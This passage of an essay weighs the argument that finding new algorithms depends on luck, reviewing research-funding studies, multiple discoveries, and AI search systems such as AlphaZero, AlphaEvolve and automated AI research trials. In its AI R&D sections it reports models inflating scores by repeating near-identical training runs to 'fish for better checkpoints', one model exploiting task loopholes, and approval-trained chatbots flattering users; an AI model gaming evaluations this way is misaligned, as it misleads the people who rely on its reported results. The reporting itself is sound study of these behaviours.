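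They also had two experts classify 38 pairs by hand, using a different list of diseases. They shuffled the summaries so that the experts could not tell which belonged together. The experts found an unexpected disease in 18 of the 19 pairs where the classifier had found one, and in 4 of the 19 where it had not. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the crossings between fields are real.

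### Why an unexpected category is not an unforeseen technology

Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that a category they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators or anyone else in the field. A paper on diabetes, for example, may mention kidney damage because everyone in the field knows that diabetes causes it. The 70% figure is therefore not the share of research that turned up something nobody had planned.

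A more basic problem with using the figure as evidence about unknown unknowns is that every unexpected category was already on the NIH's list. The classifier has no label for a field that does not yet exist, so the study could not have detected a discovery that created one. The figure measures how often research moves from one known subject to another.

On the other hand, the method misses surprises that stay within a subject. Cade's discovery would have counted as entirely expected, since he set out to treat mania and did. So the true share of papers with a surprising result could be lower or higher than 70%.

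The 13% figure may be more useful, because it shows how rarely research left its subject altogether. Nearly nine in ten papers kept at least one of the grant's categories, so someone who funds cancer research can expect most of the resulting papers to relate to cancer, even if many also bear on other subjects. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers looked only at the most highly cited papers.

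Aslan and colleagues studied *requests for applications*, in which the NIH sets money aside for a narrowly defined topic. Papers from these grants were about 4 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category, after adjusting for factors such as the grant's size and number of categories. Opponents of planning would expect targeted money to produce fewer surprises. The difference is small and may not be an effect of targeting, but it counts against that expectation.

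Scientists may describe the work they already want to do in whatever terms will get it funded. Mark McKenna, a law professor, raised this possibility in the online review journal Jotwell when discussing an earlier study by Bhaven Sampat, one of Aslan's co-authors. Sampat had found that nearly half of the drugs he could link to NIH grants were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address. If an applicant presents a general study of cell growth as cancer research to get funding, later results outside cancer will look like luck. The same behaviour could explain why targeted calls seem to yield more surprises, since a narrow call gives applicants more reason to stretch their descriptions.

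Researchers do change course, however. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* describes interviews with 21 biomedical scientists. Almost all of them brought up serendipity, and several said that failed experiments had led to it. They also gave reasons unrelated to luck, such as institutions moving malaria researchers to work on COVID and collaborators offering new data or skills. One scientist compared some funders to trains, which can reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore the countryside. A scientist with the second kind of funder can follow a promising lead that appears during the work, which is neither sticking to a fixed plan nor relying on luck alone.

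The NIH study also leaves out some failures. The researchers had to drop grants that produced no papers, so they could not compare how often planned and unplanned work failed.

### Tracing technologies back to their sources

Another approach is to start from finished technologies and ask where the ideas in them came from. Two parts of the US government did this in the 1960s and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

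The Department of Defense's *Project Hindsight* (1969) examined twenty military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. Teams of specialists compared most of these systems with an older one that had done roughly the same job, looking for science and technology that the older one had not used. They traced the improvements back to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

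About 61% of the events were aimed at a specific military system. More than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. In Hindsight's best-known figure, only about 0.3% of the events, or roughly two out of 710, were undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) also traced the events that led to five innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemical technique that traps molecules in a frozen gas). All five originated in research without a practical mission. Such research made up about 70% of the events and peaked twenty to thirty years before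 the innovation appeared.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only work done since the Second World War, a period of about twenty years, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Roughly three-quarters of the undirected research in TRACES was complete fifteen to twenty years before the innovation, so a window like Hindsight's would have missed most of it.

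Suppose an invention depended on 70 undirected events and 30 directed ones, about the proportions that TRACES found. If 54 of the undirected events are more than twenty years old and all the directed ones are recent, a study that looks back only twenty years would count 16 undirected events out of 46. The undirected share falls from 70% to 35%, although the history of the invention is the same. Undirected events can be expected to be older because, according to the Department of Defense report, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a system, while some undirected research took twenty or more.

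But 35% is still far above 0.3%, so the window cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison with an older system must also have mattered. Sherwin and Isenson, two of the people behind the study, report in their *Science* article *Project Hindsight* that only 10% of the innovations existed when the earlier system was designed. If both an old missile and its replacement relied on the same nineteenth-century physics, the physics did not count, because it was not part of the improvement. Hindsight therefore measured what made new versions better than old ones, whereas TRACES examined where whole inventions came from. The two teams also classified research differently, and each team's result suited the agency that funded it.

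The difference between inventions and upgrades probably matters more to the haystack argument than the dispute over dates. It suggests that targeted search is very good at improving known kinds of technology, while new kinds more often depend on work that was not aimed at them. This is close to Kruel's view that intelligence is mainly useful for adapting earlier discoveries. However, Sherwin and Isenson also found that most of the gain in performance came from many innovations working together. Dozens of modest, directed improvements could add up to a much better weapon, which is some evidence for the commenter's suggestion to Kruel that many small steps might amount to a leap.

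Undirected research can still be guided by earlier results, and a long delay does not show that the final step was hard to see. In 1926, the German physicist Hans Busch worked out that a magnetic coil can focus a beam of electrons much as a glass lens focuses light. He was not trying to build a microscope, but his result was a strong hint that someone could, and Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll built one five years later.

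Both projects started from successes and worked backwards, so they could show that a technology had used undirected research, but not how much undirected research was never used. If 70% of the events behind an invention were undirected, that may be because undirected research is unusually fruitful or because there was a lot of it.

### When several people find the same thing

Two people often make the same discovery at around the same time, which would seldom happen if there were no clues to what could be discovered. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more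 people had made independently. They thought that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together.

Merton went further and argued that *multiples*, his term for discoveries that several people make independently, are the normal pattern in science. Many discoveries are credited to only one person because the rivals heard the news and stopped working on them.

This is a serious objection to Kruel's third premise. If 1,000 people each pick one candidate at random from a billion, the chance that at least two of them pick the same one is about 1 in 2,000. The space of possible ideas is far larger than a billion, so people searching it at random would almost never coincide. Something must have led Darwin and Wallace to the same small part of that space, and we know some of what it was. Both had travelled widely and seen how species vary from place to place, and both had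 read Thomas Malthus on the struggle for food.

The lists of multiples show that something had narrowed the field enormously, but the final choice could still have been luck. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. By chance alone, about a quarter of the apples would have two or more hands on them. So multiples are common even among blind searchers if there are about as many searchers as candidates. Narrowing a billion candidates to a thousand takes about twenty halvings, and getting from a thousand to one takes only ten more.

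The lists also have weaknesses. Two discoveries that share a name may differ substantially in content, as Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus did. The sociologist Susan Cozzens, cited by Yaqub, suggested that multiples may partly result from how scientists settle disputes over who was first. Nobody has a complete list of discoveries, so we cannot say what fraction were multiples.

A better reply in Kruel's defense is that researchers learn where to look from earlier accidents. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating other people's experiments with electrical discharges in glass tubes when he noticed a glow he could not explain, which led him to discover X-rays. Within about three months, Henri Becquerel in Paris and Silvanus Thompson in London had independently discovered radioactivity when they found that uranium gives off penetrating rays. Both had been testing whether materials that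 glow also emit something like X-rays. Their discovery was a multiple because both were following up Röntgen's accident.

That reply seems right. If one accident can point to several later discoveries, a searcher doesn't need luck at every step. The speed of the whole chain then depends on how often someone makes a discovery that no earlier one pointed to, and on how long people take to notice it. The history of X-rays suggests that noticing can be the slow part. Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, made an X-ray photograph by accident in 1890 and put it away as a curiosity. Nobody followed it up for five years. An AI that checked every odd result could save a lot of time in such cases, even if it were no better at causing accidents.

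### Giving scientists more freedom

None of this shows how a funder or searcher should divide effort between aiming and exploring. That requires comparing people who search in different ways. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded under two systems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, chooses people more than projects, supports them for years and tolerates early failure. The NIH has shorter review cycles and asks for more specific proposals.

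The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks outstanding scientists, who would do well anyway. So the researchers compared its investigators mainly with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on ordinary grants, giving more weight to those whose records resembled the investigators'. They then looked at how each group's output changed after the appointments.

The Howard Hughes investigators published about 40% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and roughly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. They also had about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited earlier work. Their research topics changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of work.

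These scientists had more hits and more flops, as we would expect from people taking larger risks. But they also published more papers overall, so the share that flopped barely changed, while the share that were big hits rose by about 40%. These figures may understate how much freedom increased failure, since a project that fails completely often produces no paper and so does not count as a flop.

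The result may also overstate the programme's effect. Nintil, a blog about science and its funding, describes the effect as perhaps too good to be true, and notes that Azoulay is unsure how well the model would scale beyond a small elite. The Howard Hughes selectors may have seen promise that did not yet show in publication records, and the investigators they chose got money and prestige as well as freedom.

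The study also does not show that undirected exploration works. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute let experts follow their own judgement about what was promising, rather than telling them to try things at random, and that judgement is a source of guidance about where to look. If knowledge gave no such guidance, it would be hard to explain why giving excellent scientists more freedom helps.

Ordinary funding seems to discourage risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 rounds of funding for the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways: whether the results were extreme, whether they disrupted earlier work, whether the scientist had moved away from their own past research, and whether they had moved away from what others were doing. The riskiest tenth of grants had a renewal rate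 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. But more novel work was renewed more often, so reviewers do not seem to object to new ideas themselves.

Reviewers may have good reasons to be careful. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty could be excessive, partly because patents cited the risky grants more often once they had been renewed. But if reviewers set a higher bar for risky work, the risky grants that pass will be better than average, so we can't infer from their later success how the rejected ones would have done. The penalty still matters when using the pace of past science to judge what search can achieve. Human researchers' careers depended on renewals, so they have probably explored less widely than they could have.

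### How a good lead can narrow a search

Scientists may also explore too little because they already know something useful. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an experiment. The effect is named after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

The researchers recruited 180 people, mostly students in Vienna, to look for gems in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. Players knew that any mountain had a 60% chance of a topaz, 20% of a ruby and 20% of a diamond. In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Everyone chose a mountain, saw what the group had found, and then chose again. Players who chose the same mountain each got the full value of its gem, so one person's discovery benefited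 the whole group.

In some rounds the researchers revealed the contents of one mountain at the start. Revealing a diamond helped the group, and revealing a topaz made no clear difference. But when the group learned where a ruby was, its earnings were about 5% lower than with no information. Players then explored far fewer of the other mountains, and groups were 56% less likely to find a diamond when one existed.

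A numerical example from the paper shows why sensible people do this. Suppose the three kinds of find are worth 0, 6 and 15, with chances of 70%, 10% and 20%. An unexplored option is then worth 3.6 on average. If everyone knows where a 6 is, a player who takes it twice gets 12. A player who explores first expects 3.6 from that choice, then has a 20% chance of repeating a 15 and an 80% chance of going back to the 6, for an expected total of 11.4. So each player takes the 6, and nobody finds the 15. With no information, five players spread out over the five options and average 14.6 each.

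Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of several thousand diseases. One of their examples is Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL ("good") cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1. This drew attention away from other candidates, and researchers didn't identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, the early leads were weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the gene in 1991.

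Across all the diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterward than those with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs came roughly two to three years later. The delay also appeared among diseases for which scientists eventually found a better gene, so a lack of better genes to find can't fully explain it. Scientists tend to study genes that humans share with laboratory mice because it is convenient, and diseases for which more of these genes happened to be moderately promising had the same problem.

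One reason for caution is that the database they used scores a gene partly by how many sources support its link to the disease. A gene can therefore score highly partly because many people have studied it, which makes it harder to tell whether a high score reflects a breakthrough or just the attention the gene has received.

Moderate finds can thus act like the dead ends in the robot maze. This result supports broad exploration, as did the models in which random experiments beat theory-driven ones. It is weaker evidence that searchers depend on luck, because the players, like the searcher in Weitzman's model, had a list of options with known odds.

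The players' incentives caused the harm, not the information. If the five players in the numerical example had shared their winnings, they would have sent one person to the known 6 and four to the unexplored options, and averaged about 15.4 each. In the experiment, the effect also disappeared when only one player could earn from each mountain, since latecomers then had to look elsewhere. A company running thousands of copies of an AI could divide them in the same way, assigning some to the best current lead and the rest to everything else it could think of.

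## What AI systems have found, and how they searched

AI systems now carry out some of the searches that Kruel expected to depend on luck. Their logs can record every candidate they tried, including the failures that human scientists leave out of their papers. So far, the systems have done best on problems for which someone had already written a test of the answer.

### Chess from the rules alone

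Kruel asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. He also asked, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, what an existing program still needed "to quickly evolve vastly superhuman capabilities in its narrow area of expertise". Google DeepMind answered both questions in December 2017 with AlphaZero.

AlphaZero has a neural network that looks at a chess position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. At first these estimates are random. They improve as follows:

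1. Before each move, the program looks ahead through possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely examined.
2. It plays a move that stood up well to this examination, and continues against itself until the game ends.
3. It adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to what looking ahead revealed and to the result of the game.
4. It starts again with the improved network.

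AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training. It trained for nine hours in all, playing 44 million games, and then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Critics said the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a later 1,000-game match on fairer terms, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

During the nine hours, 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, which would have taken one such chip about five years. This fits Kruel's point that trials use up resources, but it also shows that they take little calendar time with enough machines.

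The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, so 44 million is a tiny fraction of them. The program could learn from so few because a move that works in one position often works in similar ones, and because every game ends with a result.

There were also hints of the method itself. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had improved by playing against itself in the 1950s. In a reply preserved in a copy of Kruel's post, *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, a reader pointed out that a general learning program called AIXI-MC could already teach itself Pac-Man, and suggested that two copies of the program might gradually teach each other chess. So the missing algorithm that Kruel cited was a known unknown, and at least one reader had a fair idea of where to look for it.

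AlphaZero is a weaker counterexample to his main conclusion. It found a way of playing chess, but people had designed its learning algorithm, which stayed the same throughout.

### Programs that improve programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, searches for algorithms directly. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns a score. The system then repeats a loop:

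1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others that did well or took a different approach.
2. It shows these programs and their scores to a language model, which proposes changes to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the new program, starting with quick tests that weed out the worst failures.
4. The system stores promising programs in the database, which keeps several separate groups so that one early success does not crowd out everything else.

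AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice handles 4 × 4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49. The saving grows when a program breaks a large table into smaller blocks and applies the method at every level. After ten levels, enough for a table with about a million rows, AlphaEvolve's method uses 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

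The evaluator did much to make this possible by measuring partial progress, unlike the single lamp in the panel of switches, which shows only success or failure. AlphaEvolve was improving a program that looked for multiplication methods from many random starting points. The program's score depended on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and on how many of the starting points led there. A program that reached 49 from a third of its starting points therefore beat one that reached 49 from a tenth, although neither had improved on Strassen.

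Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. These results are more informative than a list of successes because they include the problems where the system found no improvement. However, the problems were not a random sample of mathematics, since each had to have an evaluator that a computer could run.

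AlphaEvolve also made part of the software for training Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so this is a small case of an AI helping to improve its successors. Halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% cuts. This is compatible with the suggestion by one of Kruel's early critics that many small improvements could amount to a leap, but such a leap depends on many more improvements being there to find.

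These results count strongly against the haystack argument on the open-answer reading. Nobody knew the 48-multiplication method, yet the search found it after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible programs.

### A learning rule reached by small steps

In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a discovery closer to the one Kruel had in mind. They automated the search for a reinforcement-learning rule, which determines how a program changes its behaviour as it tries actions and receives rewards, such as points in a video game. People had designed nearly all the leading rules.

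Oh and colleagues represented the rule as a neural network. A population of game-playing programs learned Atari games using the current version of the rule. The researchers then calculated a *meta-gradient*, an estimate of how small changes to the rule would affect how well the programs learned. They changed the rule slightly in the direction estimated to improve learning most, then repeated the process.

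The resulting rule did better than leading human-designed ones on the Atari games, and also on some tasks not used in the search. Finding the best rule took about 600 million steps of play per game, roughly as many as three ordinary experiments on the same games would use.

This search followed a single line of small, measured improvements, without a conceptual insight or a wide exploration of different ideas. That was enough to beat the human designs, although novelty search outperformed this kind of search in deceptive mazes. The meta-gradient is a signpost in the strict sense, because it indicates which untested changes are likely to help. Premise 3, that no signposts lead to unknown unknowns, therefore fails for at least one kind of learning algorithm.

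Oh and colleagues designed the search space themselves. They found a way to describe rules that was broad enough to include new ones and smooth enough for small changes to lead from one rule to another. A completely different conception of reinforcement learning would lie outside this space, so somebody would have to think of it before the search could reach it. The search also relied on rewards that were already defined. Deciding what to reward is one of the hardest parts of reinforcement learning outside games, as companies learned when chatbots trained on users' approval began to flatter those users.

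### Proofs of old conjectures

The most famous recent successes are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem in a five-page paper that bears the name of its model Claude.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space carries some smaller part of the space into itself, as a rotation in ordinary three-dimensional space does with its axis. Mathematicians had wondered about this for decades. The paper constructs a counterexample for the standard kind of space, known as a Hilbert space, so the answer there is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 post on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports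 that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, that the company's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Both questions were known unknowns, so the proofs do not show that an AI can find questions nobody has posed. They do show more than success on a benchmark would, because small gains raise a benchmark score, but a proof fails if one essential step is missing. If a proof had 50 steps, with 20 plausible choices at each, there would be about 10⁶⁵ combinations, so a searcher who found the right one must have had some way of telling good steps from bad.

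A search for a mathematical proof can be guided in several ways. A prover can check an intermediate result before going on, and earlier work can indicate what sort of answer to expect. For example, by the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed transformations with no invariant subspace in infinite-dimensional spaces other than Hilbert space, which made it more plausible that one exists in Hilbert space too.

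The proofs also make the distinction between known and unknown unknowns less clear, because an old question can be settled by an idea that nobody has had before. Similarly, people can search for a better learning algorithm without knowing which ideas will lead to it. Kruel's second premise, that the algorithms that matter most are unknown unknowns, may be true without making a rapid discovery much less likely.

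### Designs that a search cannot reach

A search cannot find an answer it has no way to express, even when the question has been posed. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) try to address this problem in *Large Discovery Models*. They define unknown unknowns as designs beyond a search's "current effective reach". A design can be out of reach because the space is too big for the search to get to it, or because it is so unfamiliar that the system's predictions about it are meaningless. They call testing an uncertain design within reach *exploration*, and bringing new designs within reach *discovery*.

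Their system combines a language model, which proposes designs, with a statistical model that learns from the test results:

1. The language model reads the history of the search and proposes a set of designs.
2. The statistical model predicts each design's score, μ(*x*), and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, σ(*x*).
3. The system gives each design a value that rewards both promise and uncertainty. One version is *a*(*x*) = μ(*x*) + √β × σ(*x*), where β sets the weight on uncertainty.
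4. It chooses which design to test, ideally with a probability proportional to *p*(*x*) × e^(η*a*(*x*)). Here *p*(*x*) is how likely the language model is to propose the design, and η sets how much the value counts.
5. It adds the result to the history. If progress stalls, the language model can change the description of the search space, for example by adding a feature that no earlier design had.

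Suppose the language model proposes a familiar design 80% of the time and a strange one 20% of the time. The familiar design has a predicted score of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and the strange one has 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.30. With β = 1, their values are 0.75 and 0.80. With η = 10, the strange design's chance of selection rises from 20% to 29%, even though its predicted score is lower. But if the language model would never propose the strange design, *p*(*x*) is zero and its chance of selection stays at zero regardless of the other numbers.

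Yu and colleagues tested the system on three tasks.

| Task | Tests allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a program that trains a small language model | Five minutes of training per test | Error fell from 1.007 to 0.934, against 0.977 for a language model working alone |
| Design part of an antibody | 200 for each of five targets | Binding energy 18% lower (better) than with a language model alone |
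| Design a drug-like molecule that scores well on two measures | 80 | Combined measure of success 62% higher than with a language model alone |

In the first task, the new system's improvement was 2.4 times as large as the language model's. That comparison overstates the new system's advantage, because the language model had only about 255 attempts. In a longer trial of 875 experiments, a language model working alone reduced the error to about 0.956. If that trial started from the same point, the new system's improvement was only about 1.4 times as large as the language model's.

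Most of the changes that the system kept were also familiar to AI researchers. They included squared-ReLU, a variation on a standard component, and Muon, a method for adjusting a network's settings. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that what is new to the system may already be known to others. The experiment still shows that a search can widen its own range.

When the researchers prevented the system from adding new features to its description of the programs, it stopped improving at a worse level. This is good evidence that enlarging the search space helped. Rewarding uncertainty also helped, since a version that considered only predicted scores did well at first but then fell behind.

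The antibody task has about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences, so 200 tests cover roughly one in a trillion. Yu and colleagues still class it as a known-unknown problem, because anyone can write down the rules for forming a sequence. Their system did about as well as AntBO, a program built specially for antibodies. The researchers class only the molecule task as a search for unknown unknowns, because nobody can list all the possible molecules in advance. Even there, they chose both measures of success beforehand and scored the molecules with computer models, without making any or testing them in a laboratory.

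One of their side experiments bears on Kruel's suggestion that noise in the human brain helps people make discoveries. In the molecule task, the system did best when the language model's proposals were as random as the researchers tried making them. It also did better when it was stricter about which proposals to test. Both findings fit Campbell's account of discovery as blind variation followed by selection, although the model's proposals were far from blind because it was trained on a great deal of chemistry.

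Yu and colleagues also provide a mathematical analysis, which starts by dividing a search's shortfall into two parts. Let *R*(*x*\*) be the score of the best possible design, *R*(*x*ₜ) the score of the design tested at step *t*, and *B*ₜ the best score among designs then within reach. Then

*R*(*x*\*) − *R*(*x*ₜ) = [*R*(*x*\*) − *B*ₜ] + [*B*ₜ − *R*(*x*ₜ)].

The first bracket is the loss from designs being out of reach, and the second is the loss from not choosing the best design within reach. The theorem puts a limit on the average shortfall. In well-behaved problems, more tests reduce the part of that limit that comes from not yet knowing which reachable designs are good. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the first bracket will shrink. That depends on whether the language model comes up with designs closer to the best one, which is the point Kruel disputes.

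### Inventing new training methods

One way to test the haystack argument is to withhold from an AI a method that people recently discovered and see whether the AI can find something equally good. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this in 2026, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results.

The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Any technique with a gain comparable to SDPO's would do, so they did not have to rediscover SDPO itself.

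Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. With the same training time, it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have reached even that by copying older methods. Epoch AI puts Fable 5's figure at 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. The best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations higher than a single run. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An evaluator that a searcher can fool in this way directs effort towards methods that do not work.

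A second part of the experiment weakens this apparently strong support for Kruel. Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details, still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. If models cannot match a method after reading about it, their failure to invent it may have little to do with a lack of signposts. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

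Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI a less clearly defined task. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was prepared for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for a conference.

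They rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI had done all the engineering without help, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Its first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, which suggests that both had followed the same clues.

The AI searched poorly when its first ideas ran into difficulty. For the persona question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. For the detection question, it considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments. With 110 hours left, it began to argue that no such detector could exist. It finished both projects with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

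The AI regularly sent its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The AI usually responded by adding qualifications or narrowing its claim, and it did not start again. The robots in the maze similarly kept getting closer to a wall when they should have gone back. A searcher can learn from a rejection that the present approach is not good enough, but may learn little about which other approach to try.

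Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools. The AI used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. The result was again poor. The earlier attempt had explored too little and this one explored too much, so the common weakness seems to be judgement about when to change course.

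These experiments support Kruel's conclusion for the models and time limits involved, but give only limited support to his reasons. There were only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the AI had to submit a paper even if it had found nothing. The researchers disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its poor result in Epoch AI's test.

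In other tests, AI systems have mostly produced competent but unoriginal work. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models without internet access try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting program took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, did far better than the rest. However, no model produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones.

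*An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a post on LessWrong, collects similar findings. An AI made one program 142 times faster by replacing slow general-purpose code with calls to a standard mathematical library. In a competition to train a small language model quickly, two AI contributions saved about 1% each, whereas Muon, which humans invented, had brought a 21% speed-up. However, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* credits Fable 5 with innovations that older models had not managed in a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. It also reports that Fable 5 was good at exploiting loopholes in the task.

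Fast progress may not require original ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

### An enzyme system nobody had asked about

There is much less evidence about the unasked-question reading. The best-known candidate is a discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

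Altogether the agents worked for nearly 20,000 hours, about as many as one person would work in ten years. Few laboratories could explore so broadly on that scale. But the search had more direction than the word "unknown" suggests. Biologists have been searching DNA databases for relatives of CRISPR for years, and they know some of the patterns that such systems leave. Although nobody had asked about this particular system, the general question of whether there were others like CRISPR was already being asked, and it provided a criterion for recognising one.

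The extent of human guidance is also in dispute. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen and called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

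If the two discoveries were independent, they are another multiple discovery like those Ogburn and Thomas collected. That would suggest that something in the data or in earlier research led both groups to the same finding, contrary to Kruel's third premise. If the AI benefited from the Copenhagen work or from close human direction, then that help pointed it to the finding, and the case is little evidence of what AI can find on its own.

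The value of the discovery is uncertain as well. In early October, the function of the enzyme system was still unknown. CRISPR's function was also unknown at first. In 1987, Japanese researchers studying a bacterial gene noticed an odd pattern of repeated DNA nearby and could not explain it. Experiments showed twenty years later that the repeats were part of a defence against viruses, and gene editing came five years after that. Spotting an unfamiliar pattern can be quicker than the laboratory work that follows, and AI may not speed up that work nearly as much.

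Kirgis and colleagues report a smaller example from AI research. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations. While working on the persona question, Opus 4.8 found that training only on the *style* of such answers did not have this effect. The human authors considered this potentially interesting, although the AI had failed to answer the question they set. A search for one thing can evidently turn up something of interest on another subject, as the Viagra trials did, but here the AI needed people to recognise that this was the more interesting part of its work.

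### Successes without a count of failures

A single confirmed success refutes a claim that something is impossible. AlphaZero refuted such a claim about chess, and the new learning rule refuted the idea that search cannot improve on human-designed learning algorithms. But Kruel's conclusion is about how long an AI would need to find much better algorithms, and a few successes cannot settle that unless we also know how many attempts were made and what resources they used. Companies announce the searches that work and have little reason to publicise the others.

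Kirgis and colleagues explain how judging AI systems by their accepted papers can mislead people. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about one submission in four, and a fresh round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a system writes weak papers that each have a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Readers who hear only about the accepted papers will greatly overestimate the system.

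Human successes are selected too: SDPO became the standard in Epoch AI's comparison because it worked. If fifty groups had looked for a better training method and only one had found SDPO, the typical group would also have achieved much less than SDPO's full gain. The figures of 15% and 2% show that two models did worse than a human team whose search had succeeded. To compare how well people and AI search, someone would have to give both the same question before anyone knew the answer, and count every attempt.

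## How fast AI could improve its own algorithms: past progress, growth models and current measurements

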